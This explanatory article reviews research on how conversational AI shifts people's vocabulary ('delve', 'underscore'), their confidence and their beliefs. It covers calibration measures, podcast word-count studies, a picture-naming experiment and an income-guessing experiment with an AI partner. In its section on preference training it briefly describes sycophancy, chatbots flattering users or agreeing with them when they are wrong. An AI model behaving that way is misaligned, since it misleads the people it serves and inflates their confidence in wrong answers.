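# How Conversational AI Changes What People Say, How Sure They Feel and What They Believe

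## What is measured, and what was known from human pairs

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Each one uses a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. People use chatbots to draft letters, look things up, get advice and check their own work, and researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science study how this affects them. Most of that research concerns changes in the words people use, how sure they are of their answers, or what they believe.

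What people say, how sure they feel and what they believe can each change without the others, so evidence of one change is not evidence of another. A student can start writing "underscore" after a month with a chatbot and keep the same opinions. Someone who checks an answer against an AI that gives the same one may go from fairly sure to very sure without changing the answer. A person can also drop a belief halfway through a conversation without picking up any of the AI's phrases. Researchers measure each kind of change differently. For words, they mostly count how often a word appears per million words, then compare the rates before and after a date or between groups.

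### Measuring confidence

Self-confidence here means how likely a person thinks their own answer is to be right. A participant who answers a question and sets a slider to 70% has reported a self-confidence of 70% in that answer. Stated confidence is the level of certainty an AI gives with its answer, as a number ("80%") or in words ("I'm certain"). Researchers can check both against the facts, and either can be inaccurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, an experiment in which people predicted strangers' incomes alongside an AI, note that many machine-learning models show more confidence than their accuracy warrants and others show less. People's self-confidence varies with things like gender and occupation as well as with how hard the question is.

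Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person gets 70% of her 70%-confident answers right. A single answer reveals almost nothing about this, so researchers collect many, sort them into bands by confidence, and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in the band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

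Suppose someone answers ten questions. On four of them, her confidence averages 60% and she gets three right, so her accuracy is 75%, 15 points above her average confidence. On the other six, her confidence averages 90% and she also gets three right, so her accuracy is 50%, 40 points below her average confidence.

ECE = (4/10 × 0.15) + (6/10 × 0.40) = 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30

So her confidence is, on average, 30 points away from her accuracy. The vertical bars in the formula make every gap positive. Without them, the error would be only 18 points, the difference between her average confidence of 78% and her overall accuracy of 60%, because her underconfidence on the hesitant answers would cancel part of her overconfidence on the rest.

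Now suppose a very sure partner nudges her hesitant answers up from 60% to 70% and leaves everything else alone. Her ECE falls to 0.26. She has become better calibrated by picking up someone else's certainty, though she knows nothing she didn't know before. If the partner had pushed up the six answers she was already too sure of, her ECE would have risen. Whether borrowed confidence does harm depends on where the borrower started. (ECE also has a blind spot. Someone who reports 60% on every question and gets 60% of them right scores a perfect zero, and yet her confidence is useless for working out which answers to double-check.)

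Confidence alignment is the shift of a person's confidence towards the level a partner shows. The term is unrelated to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Li and colleagues measure confidence alignment as the distance between a person's average confidence over a block of questions and the AI's average. If the distance shrinks, confidence has aligned. This measure is fairly crude, since two partners can have identical averages over forty questions and be sure about entirely different ones.

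When a person and an AI both answer a question, the final answer is the joint decision. Researchers measure two ways it can go wrong. Over-reliance is the share of questions on which the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the final answer was wrong. Under-reliance is the share on which the person was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the final answer was wrong. Both measures require recording the person's first answer before the AI's appears. Otherwise, when the final answer matches the AI's wrong answer, researchers can't tell whether the person over-relied on the AI or would have made the same mistake anyway.

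### Measuring persuasion

Many beliefs, especially political ones, have no agreed correct answer, so researchers measure how much people's beliefs change. They randomly assign participants to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that has none, then ask how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. If average agreement is 58 in the first group and 50 in the second, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points.

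Asking the same people before and after a conversation isn't enough to measure persuasion, because their answers can also shift with ten minutes' thought about the question, the day's news, or a guess about what the researchers hope to find. People in the control group live through the same news and answer the same questions, so subtracting their average removes whatever the two groups have in common. If the control group also chats with an AI, but about something unrelated, the subtraction removes the effect of chatting with an AI as well, and the remaining difference is due to the persuasion. Random assignment matters because it makes the two groups alike on average at the start. The method can't show who moved, since an effect of 8 points could mean that everybody shifted by 8 or that one person in ten shifted by 80.

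### Words and confidence between people

Most of the ideas behind the AI studies come from research on people talking to people. *Lexical alignment in triadic communication* notes in its review of the field that speakers adopt each other's words, grammar, pronunciation and body posture. Theories differ on why. According to one, people reuse a word mainly because having just heard it makes it easier to produce. Under this theory, the listener's needs play only a minor part, and copying a word does not imply agreement.

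Evidence from conversation also suggests that one kind of copying can't be used as a measure of another. *Alignment in Multimodal Interaction* describes a spot-the-difference game in which the number of times a partner had used a word predicted whether the other player took it up. Players also copied each other's gestures, but the objects for which they shared words were not systematically the ones for which they shared gestures. *Mechanisms of alignment* distinguishes the language speakers share from their understanding of the situation they are talking about. Sometimes both change together. In one exchange it analyses, a speaker asks if a friend's evening class is on Mondays, hears that it is on Wednesdays, and repeats "Wednesday", both copying the word and correcting the belief. A count of repeated words would not show whether the speaker had corrected a belief or only repeated the word.

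Early research on shared confidence had more encouraging results. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a faint odd-one-out. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. In 15 pairs whose members had similar ability, the joint decisions were more accurate than the better member's own. This benefit disappeared when pairs could not talk, even though they saw each other's choices and learned the right answer after every round. Pairs who could talk still benefited when they were never told the right answers.

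The model that fitted these results supposes that partners pass on only how sure they are. If s₁ and s₂ are two people's sensitivities (roughly, how small a difference in contrast each can reliably pick up), the best a pair can do by sharing confidence is:

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

Two equally sensitive partners are together about 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. If one partner has only a fifth of the other's sensitivity, the pair's sensitivity is 1.2 ÷ √2, or about 0.85, times that of the better partner, so the pair does worse than its better member would alone. The pair breaks even when the weaker partner has about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity. A confidence report combines how strong the evidence looked with how reliable the observer is, and the listener can't separate the two, so the weaker partner's certainty gets too much weight. Bahrami and colleagues tested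 this by secretly adding visual noise to one partner's display, and most of the pairs below the 40% mark did worse than their better member.

The benefit may not require conversation. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced it by pairing people who never interacted and taking the more confident person's answer each time. But when most participants were wrong, this rule produced worse decisions than the better individual's, because confidence tracks what most people think rather than what is true. People follow a similar rule anyway, which psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". *Does interaction matter?* describes it as judging how reliable information is by the confidence that comes with it.

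Partners often mean different things by "fairly sure", although all of this assumes they mean about the same. Bang (2015), in *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, gives the example of two football referees who disagree about whether the ball crossed the line. If one of them habitually sounds surer, his view wins even when he is less likely to be right. Bang had 30 pairs of students in Tehran perform a visual task both alone and together. They rated their confidence on a six-point scale, and the more confident answer automatically counted as the joint decision. Partners became more alike in confidence when they worked together. Adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between their average confidence levels was 0.28 when they worked alone and 0.69 when they worked together. The gap in their accuracy was slightly larger in the joint condition, so they had become more alike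 by adjusting how they reported their certainty. In a second experiment, partners were still doing this after 384 rounds with feedback on every one.

Converging on a similar level of confidence works fairly well for partners of similar ability, but it works badly for unequal ones, because the better partner should sound surer in proportion to how much better he is. Bang found that the better members were only slightly more confident, by a margin that didn't reliably grow with the gap in accuracy. The more unequal the pair, the further it fell short of its best possible joint performance. Based on his simulations, convergence should help an unequal pair only when the worse partner starts out more confident. Two people can both adjust their confidence, but in Li and colleagues' experiment the AI's confidence was fixed in advance, so only the person's could change.

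A shift in reported confidence does not show whether people feel surer. In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung gave participants partners who were secretly computer-generated. All the partners were about 80% accurate, but one kind averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%. Participants reported confidence 4.5 to 7.5 points higher with the more confident partner, while their accuracy hardly changed. That is a large shift for this task, where participants were only about five points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

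To test how confident participants felt, the experimenters sometimes offered them a second, easier look at the display, reasoning that someone who felt sure would decline it. When participants had no feedback, they tended to decline more often with the more confident partner, which suggests that their feelings had changed. When they had feedback and the more confident answer counted for the pair, their reports shifted without that change in behaviour. The contrast was significant in the first experiment but not in the larger second one, although a question-by-question analysis supported it in both. There is solid evidence that people report more confidence, but weaker evidence that they feel it.

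The effect extends beyond sliders and visual displays to ordinary spoken discussion. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) put general-knowledge questions to 105 pairs and found that partners' confidence converged when they talked. Discussion brought the largest gains in accuracy, but the convergence did not account for them. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that the less confident partner's confidence usually rises by more than the other's falls, and that pairs often become more confident without becoming more accurate.

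### Why chatbots sound the way they do

A chatbot's manner comes partly from a training step that follows its initial training on text. Developers show people two or more answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to make that kind of answer more likely. The original method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer one, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model directly from people's choices.

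Very slight preferences among human raters may be enough to change which words a model uses. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before training on raters' choices and one from after it, continue nearly 10,000 half-finished medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6 in the earlier one. Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the words the later version favoured. They recruited participants in Africa and Southeast Asia because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. The abstracts with more of these words won only 52.4% of about 4,000 choices. Juzek and Ward argue that training on such choices at scale makes a model overuse the preferred words, even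 when the preference is too small to notice. This link is likely but not proven, because the two models also differed in other ways and the experiment measured raters' preferences without testing how training on them changes a model.

The same pressure should act on anything else raters prefer. Juzek and Ward cite work in which subtle preferences about bold type and emoji led to substantial differences in how models behaved. If raters also like answers that sound confident or take their side, training will favour those too, whether or not the answers are right. The tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong is called sycophancy. The rating experiment tested only words, so the effect on tone and agreeableness is inferred from how the training works.

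## Word counts in speech and writing, and an experiment on word adoption

If training on raters' choices makes a chatbot overuse certain words, people who read a lot of its output may start using those words themselves. The words have spread in writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that 3.1% of abstracts in journals from the publisher MDPI contained "enhance" in 2021 and 11.6% did in 2025. At the 2021 rate, only about a quarter as many abstracts would have contained the word in 2025. Researchers call the surplus excess vocabulary. If nothing else increased the word's use, roughly three in four of the 2025 abstracts with "enhance" contain it because of a language model. For "underscores", which rose from 0.1% to 1.9%, the estimate is 97%.

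However, a word like "enhance" may appear in an abstract because the author picked it up from a language model, or because the author asked a chatbot to polish the abstract and kept its wording. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) use the term "human-authorship indeterminacy" in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* to describe how readers often can no longer tell whether a person chose the words of a text. Counts of written words therefore combine chatbot edits with changes in how people themselves talk and write.

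Unscripted podcasts are better evidence of the words people have adopted than lectures and conference talks, which may follow a script written by a chatbot. Someone who says "delve" while answering an unexpected question has recalled the word herself, wherever she first learned it.

### Choosing the words and the recordings

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) has the largest such collection. Its July 2026 revision covers more podcasts than the first version and adds an experiment.

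They needed a list of words ChatGPT overuses that didn't depend on anyone's impression. So they took texts from before ChatGPT existed, such as scientific abstracts, and had several OpenAI models polish them, improve them or rephrase them for clarity. For each word, they compared the share of original texts that contained it, p(human), with the share of edited versions that did, p(GPT):

log-odds ratio = ln[p(GPT) ÷ (1 − p(GPT))] − ln[p(human) ÷ (1 − p(human))]

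If a word occurs in 2 of 1,000 originals and 50 of 1,000 edited versions, editing has raised its odds about 26-fold, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.3. A word that the models add as often as they remove gets 0. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much people use each model or each kind of request, so the researchers recalculated the ratio under 1,000 random mixtures of models and requests and used the median as the word's GPT score. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means that editing multiplied its odds by more than 50.

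The final scores come only from scientific abstracts edited by three models that were available before May 2024. Most people don't use ChatGPT to edit abstracts, and the size of the models' preferences varied a lot with the type of text, so the scores are a rough guide to the words people saw.

For the recordings, the researchers drew 1.4 million English-language episodes, published between January 2017 and April 2026, from a public catalogue of podcasts. They kept those with at least two speakers and four changes of speaker in a ten-minute stretch from the middle. Scripted interviews can pass that test, so three coders who didn't know what the study was about listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how scripted each sounded. They based their ratings on the "um"s, repetitions and self-corrections typical of unscripted speech. The researchers used these ratings to train a classifier,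 which was right about 90% of the time on episodes left out of its training, and then used it to sort the rest. That left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

They also transcribed everything with the same program, because YouTube's ready-made transcripts show a jump in "um" around May 2020 that probably reflects new transcription software rather than more hesitant speakers. A language model then removed false matches. Without this step, a count of "swift" would include mentions of Taylor Swift, the Swift programming language and the SWIFT banking network.

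### Building a "delve" without ChatGPT

An increase in people saying "delve" after ChatGPT's release would prove little if the word was already becoming more common. Yakura and colleagues therefore used a synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of cases that an event did not affect, used to estimate what would have happened without the event. Economists have used the method to estimate the effect of California's tobacco control programme. No single state resembles California closely enough, but a weighted mix of other states can match California's trend up to the start of the programme and then show how that trend would probably have continued without it.

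Here the event is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and words take the place of states. For every word, the researchers calculated the share of episodes that contained it each month. To build a stand-in for "delve", they first set aside the 20 words closest to it in meaning and the half of the vocabulary whose GPT scores lay furthest from zero. From the rest they took the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar course before the release. A computer then chose the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that made the blend track "delve" as closely as possible over those six years. For science and technology podcasts, the result was:

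synthetic "delve" = 0.236 × "arc" + 0.198 × "dose" + 0.161 × "convey" + 0.121 × "trauma" + 0.107 × "Mars" + smaller shares of other words

A blend that includes unrelated words such as "Mars" is a better comparison for "delve" than a blend of similar words, though it looks absurd. If people say "delve" where they used to say "explore", then "explore" falls as "delve" rises, and the gap between the two exaggerates the effect. "Mars" isn't a substitute for "delve", so it avoids this problem. The method assumes only that the blend's use changed as the use of "delve" would have without ChatGPT. That assumption can't be checked directly, and ChatGPT may have slightly changed the use of even the neutral words.

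Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes with "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers ran a placebo test. They treated each of the 100 words in the pool as if it were the one ChatGPT overuses, built a synthetic control for it from the others, and measured how much worse the fit became after the release. If r of these words did at least as badly as "delve", then:

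p = (r + 1) ÷ (100 + 1)

None did, so p is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value the test can give. Ordinary variation in how often similar words are used is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. The rise also remained when the researchers removed the ten shows that used "delve" most.

Another placebo test replaced ChatGPT's release date with 28 earlier dates, each with an 18-month follow-up that ended before the real release. If use of the words ChatGPT overuses had already been accelerating, their growth should also have sped up after a false release date in 2019 or 2020. For the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, the average change in growth was close to zero at the earlier dates and rose clearly only at the actual launch (p = 0.034, again the lowest possible value).

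Something else could still have increased the use of the same words at the same time, though it would have had to affect the particular words ChatGPT overuses. The tests also can't show how the words reached the speakers. A podcaster may have picked up "delve" from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot had edited, or from a guest.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The evidence is weaker outside science and technology. Yakura and colleagues compared the use of "delve" with its synthetic control for each group of podcasts in two six-month windows. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

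| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample across all topics | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The result for business is borderline, and the interval for education includes zero. Sports and the sample across all topics show no reliable rise. One would expect this pattern if the word spread outwards from people who follow technology, but the intervals overlap so much that the categories may differ less than they seem to.

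The gap peaked around mid-2024 and then closed. In the later window, every estimate is below zero, but only the interval for the sample across all topics excludes zero. The evidence for a return to the old level is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a fall below it. The synthetic control is also less trustworthy in this window because it was by then more than three years past the period it was built to match.

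Yakura and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. "Delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, so people may have started avoiding it. OpenAI's models had also changed. In edited abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40, while GPT-5 reduced them to 0.7 times the level in human writing. Less exposure alone could return a word to its old level, but a fall below that level would need another cause, such as speakers avoiding the word or a chatbot removing it from what they read.

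"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" also rose and stayed up. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls and 8 fell, but the change was clear for only 13 of those that rose and 2 of those that fell. The average effect was modest, and "delve" is famous partly because it is an extreme case. The fitted trend lines put the 36 words about 11% above their expected level after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report a median peak of around 50%, but that figure uses each word's highest point.

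"Underscore" was among the words whose use clearly fell in the podcasts. In scientific papers, by contrast, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found it about 21 times as often in the later of two periods as in the earlier one. Counts from published papers can therefore mislead about whether people have started saying a word more.

### A smaller study with a different answer

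Anderson and colleagues searched 1,326 episodes of 17 popular podcasts, most of them about science and technology. They collected about 22 million words, split roughly equally between a period before 2022 and the years 2023 to 2025. Each show had as many episodes in one period as in the other. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 20 appeared in the episodes. As a group, these 20 words became about 23% more frequent, more than chance would readily explain, while the frequency of 87 of their synonyms barely changed as a group.

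Results for individual words were less consistent. Only "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant" rose significantly, and "align" may have risen because podcasters now talk about AI alignment. "Crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve" rose from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, but the change was not significant.

That change is a rise of 47%, almost the same as the 44% in Yakura and colleagues' science and technology podcasts. The studies differ mainly in how sure we can be of the rise. The 47% figure comes from around 11 million words in each period, with about 32 uses of "delve" before and 50 after, so a couple of talkative guests could account for the difference. "Meticulous" more than doubled, but only from about 5 uses to 12. The Lex Fridman podcast alone supplied about a fifth of the words in the earlier period and nearly a third in the later one. Yakura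 and colleagues reduce this problem by using tens of thousands of shows and by counting the episodes that contain a word, so a guest who says "delve" ten times in an episode counts once.

The periods covered also affect the comparison. Anderson and colleagues pooled all their data from 2023 to 2025, including months before "delve" had caught on and months when its use was already declining. The 44% figure comes from the half-year just before its use peaked.

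"Crucial" fell by about 25% in the 17 podcasts, yet it is among the words with the clearest rises in the larger study. This may be partly because Anderson and colleagues compared each word with its own past, while Yakura and colleagues compared it with a synthetic control, which is a blend of other words. A word can become rarer and still rise relative to that blend if the other words are falling faster. The 17 podcasts may also be unusual.

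Anderson and colleagues are much more cautious about cause. They had no counterfactual, and they point out that many of these words were already becoming more common in writing before 2022. People may have been adopting them as they once adopted "touch base" and "awesome", and language models may have sped up a change already under way. The test with pretend release dates partly addresses this objection, since it found no earlier acceleration in podcasts. But neither study has data on which speakers used a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues say that a stronger causal claim would require following speakers over time and recording both the AI language they encounter and how their own word choices change.

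### The picture game

Yakura and colleagues did something like this on a small scale in an online experiment with 496 people, nearly all of whom had used a chatbot before. They preregistered the experiment, meaning that they filed their plan publicly in advance.

Each participant saw six pictures and questioned a chatbot to work out which one it had been given. After picking one and learning the right answer, the participant described the correct picture aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup" or "repair" rather than "fix". The word from each pair was chosen at random, so some participants got "mug" and others "cup". The game lasted 12 rounds, and each of the nine words came up in four of them.

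Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles, to take their minds off the game. Next, without the chatbot, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. Finally, they saw a picture for each pair of words and chose which of the two they would rather use for it.

During the game, participants used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. After the puzzles, with new pictures, the figures were 58% and 23%. When participants had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

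A short conversation with a chatbot can change which word people say first, mostly without their noticing. The change carried over to new pictures, so people weren't just repeating a label for something they had already described. The effect was weaker in the written choice, where both words were on the screen. About 72% of the spoken descriptions that used one of the two words used the chatbot's (assuming few people said both), compared with 63% in the written choice. That would make sense if the conversation had more effect on how easily people recalled a word than on how much they liked it.

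The experiment had no human partner for comparison. Yakura and colleagues consider the effect similar in size to those in studies of people talking to each other, so it gives no reason to think that people pick up words more readily from chatbots than from other people. Some of the effect may also be specific to the game. Participants were still describing pictures for another player, and "mug" had just worked in the same kind of game, so they may have kept it as a useful label there and gone back to "cup" in everyday conversation.

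A test a few minutes later can't rule this out. It can't show whether people still use the word the next morning, whether an afternoon with people who say "cup" reverses the effect, or whether daily chatbot use builds a habit that a single session does not. The words were also familiar and repeated several times in quick succession, whereas someone might come across "delve" twice in a week. The podcasts cover years but include no record of what the speakers had read, while the experiment controlled what people read but ended within the hour. Each study makes the other more believable, but neither followed anyone from encountering a word to using it months later.

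### Newer models overuse other things

Most of the speech evidence comes from the 18 months when GPT-3.5 was the model most people used, and that model overused certain words unusually heavily. By GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, most of these words were no longer overused in edited abstracts. Continuing to count them will suggest that chatbots' influence is fading, even if people have only switched to newer words.

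Some of the newer words are known. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists' endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's endings and none of the journalists'. The MDPI abstracts show a similar turnover. Between 2024 and 2025, the share containing "crucial" fell from 9.9% to 7.9%, while the share containing "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%.

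A model's writing can also have distinctive grammar, which is harder to spot than its word choices. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays before and after revision. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. GPT-5 mini made the largest changes of the models tested, cutting pronouns by 61% and increasing conjunctions such as "and" and "but" by 88%, which made the prose more formal and less personal. If people who read a lot of such prose began to say "I" and "we" less often, Yakura and colleagues' counts would not show it, because the researchers excluded very common words and words shorter than three letters.

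### Are people starting to sound alike?

Researchers call the possible loss of variety linguistic homogenisation. New technology has changed language before, but a handful of companies now supply text to hundreds of millions of people at once. Yakura told Scientific American that AI differs in the speed and scale of its introduction. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) connects this to an older theory of language change, in which people select from the competing forms they encounter. A model that produces some forms far more often than others changes the mix people choose from, and their choices can together change the language.

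Juzek's comparison across languages provides some support. Words meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among those the model overused in 24 of the 34 languages, including unrelated ones. When he tracked each language's top 20 overused words in real news, they had become more common in 26 languages between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The average rise was 15%, while comparison words fell by 4.5%. However, journalists can paste in AI-generated text, so published news could change in the same way in many countries without any change in how people speak. The models may also be less varied than the people who use them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research in which training models to behave as people want also reduced the variety of their concepts, and no model was as varied as a human population.

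Yakura and colleagues also simulated a network of 2,000 speakers, a tenth of whom initially preferred a certain word. They connected a single unchanging source of that word to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. The word spread well beyond the speakers in direct contact with the source, and much further than it did from one equally unchanging speaker with an ordinary number of contacts. The simulation illustrates why a central source could matter so much, but it depends on the source never changing, whereas ChatGPT went from greatly overusing "delve" to underusing it in less than three years.

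The best evidence against homogenisation comes from scientific papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71, including "delve", rose and then dropped. Yet the variety of words within papers, measured as the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, showed no significant change of trend in any of the five fields studied. Papers in mathematics and physics did not become more alike in their topics. Computer science papers did, but the convergence began well before ChatGPT. In biology and medicine, much of the apparent convergence came from standard text about things like licensing and author contributions.

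These results are evidence against a general loss of variety in scientific writing, but they don't rule out a subtler one. A paper can use many different words in every 50-word stretch and still adopt the same new words as thousands of other papers. Comparisons between papers could in principle detect this, but differences in subject matter probably hide changes in the use of a few hundred words.

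In the papers, plain words such as "good" and "happen" declined as fancier ones rose, as one would expect when a chatbot edits a text and replaces one word with another. In the podcasts, the words ChatGPT avoids did not become noticeably rarer, so speakers seem to have added "boast" and "meticulous" to their vocabulary without giving much up. This falls short of everybody sounding the same, although neither podcast study measured how much speakers differ from one another.

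## The joint-decision experiment: people's confidence follows the AI's

Borrowing a chatbot's confidence can do more harm than picking up its words, because people rely on how sure they feel when they decide which answers to check and whose answer to accept. The main evidence that people borrow confidence from an AI is the income-guessing experiment by Li and colleagues. Over the session, participants' confidence in their own answers drifted towards the AI's, and their confidence in joint decisions came very close to it. The drift was fairly small, but participants' accuracy did not justify it. The close match on joint decisions looks more striking, but a careful reasoner would have been about as confident.

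### Guessing incomes with an AI

The 270 participants, all adults living in the United States, guessed whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each stranger, including age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. They answered by moving a slider left for "less than $50,000" or right for "more", and moved it further to show greater confidence, from 51% to 100%. They made 40 guesses alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone.

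The AI was a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, not a chatbot. Its stated confidence was the probability it calculated for its answer, shown as a number. Li and colleagues picked the questions for the middle stage by hand so that the AI got 32 of the 40 right with an average stated confidence of 80.4%, which made it almost perfectly calibrated on average. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

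The AI had one of three roles, with 90 participants in each. As an adviser, it showed its answer and confidence, and the participant then gave a final answer and a second confidence rating. When the AI was a peer, the more confident of the two made the decision, with ties broken at random. In the third role, the AI's answer was always final and the participant only watched. Within each role, half the participants learned after every question whether the answers were right, while the other half found out how they had done only at the end.

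In all three roles, participants gave their own answer and self-confidence before seeing the AI's answer to that question. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university, wrongly describes participants as seeing the AI's estimate before making their predictions. Because participants answered first, their self-confidence on question 30 can't be a reaction to the AI's answer to that question, so any change in it must come from something about the first 29 questions.

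### Two kinds of confidence

Between the first stage and the middle one, the gap between participants' average self-confidence and the AI's confidence of 80.4% shrank by 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a small to medium effect. The gap widened a little when participants no longer had the AI, but it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. In the middle stage, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI. For most of them, moving towards its level therefore meant becoming more confident, even though participants' accuracy stayed flat throughout.

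Feedback weakened the drift. Participants who had no feedback moved 0.53 standard deviations closer to the AI's level while they worked with it, and were still 0.41 closer afterwards. With feedback the figures were 0.32 and 0.18, and the 0.18 could be chance. Li and colleagues reason that people who can see how often they are wrong will set their confidence by that instead. The AI's role, on the other hand, made no detectable difference. In the peer role participants had a motive to inflate their confidence, since the surer party got to decide, but people who merely watched the AI seem to have drifted too. (With 90 people per role, the experiment could have missed a small difference.)

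It is less clear whether participants felt surer. They could earn $2 for each stage in which they got more than 90% of the answers right, but nothing for accurate confidence ratings. The experiment also had no behavioural check of confidence like the second look at the display that Friedemann and colleagues offered their participants.

Only the 90 participants with an AI adviser rated their confidence in the joint decision. Their average confidence in their first answers was 7.94 points away from the AI's average. For joint decisions the gap was 2.98 points overall, 3.28 when the decision matched the AI's answer and 6.82 when it went against it. The overall gap can be smaller than both because a person may be more confident than the AI on some questions and less confident on others, and these differences partly cancel in the average. Feedback made no clear difference to any of these results.

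Only 11.9% of joint decisions differed from the AI's recommendation. In 69.1% of cases the participant agreed with the AI from the start and kept that answer, and in another 19.1% the participant switched to the AI's answer.

### How sure should they have been?

Learning that a fairly reliable source agrees with you is a good reason to become surer, so the 2.98 points may not come simply from people copying a number off the screen. We can estimate how much surer the AI's agreement should make them.

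Suppose a person is right 64% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the person gets wrong. There are only two possible answers, so the two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

both right: 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.512

both wrong: 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072

The person and the AI agree on 58.4% of questions and are both right on 51.2%, so when they agree they are right 0.512 ÷ 0.584 = 88% of the time. Someone who was 64% sure and then sees the AI give the same answer should therefore be about 88% sure, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

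When they disagree, one of them must be right:

AI right, person wrong: 0.36 × 0.80 = 0.288

person right, AI wrong: 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.128

The AI is right in 69% of disagreements (0.288 ÷ 0.416). A person who switches to its answer should therefore be about 69% sure of it, which is still more confident than she was in her original answer. If she keeps her original answer, she has a 31% chance of being right, unless she has a particular reason to trust herself on that question.

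The assumption of independent mistakes is too generous, because it predicts agreement on 58% of questions and participants agreed with the AI from the start on at least 69%. Participants and the AI probably relied on the same clues. A person and a random forest would both predict that a well-educated manager who works long hours is a high earner, and both would be wrong when he isn't. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that people who judge an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them will overrate one who shares their biases.

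The observed rate of agreement allows a correction. If the person is right 64% of the time, the AI 80%, and they agree on 69% of questions, then:

both right = (0.64 + 0.80 − 1 + 0.69) ÷ 2 = 0.565

right when they agree = 0.565 ÷ 0.69 = 82%

AI right when they disagree = (0.80 − 0.565) ÷ 0.31 = 76%

| | If mistakes are independent | With the agreement seen in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they agree | 58% | 69% |
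| How sure to be when the AI agrees | 88% | 82% |
| How sure to be after switching to the AI's answer | 69% | 76% |

When the person and the AI share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, and their disagreement is a stronger sign that the person is wrong. Either way, someone who always took the AI's answer would be right on 80% of questions and should be 80% sure on average. The participants took it 88% of the time, so a joint confidence within three points of 80.4% is close to what good calibration would require.

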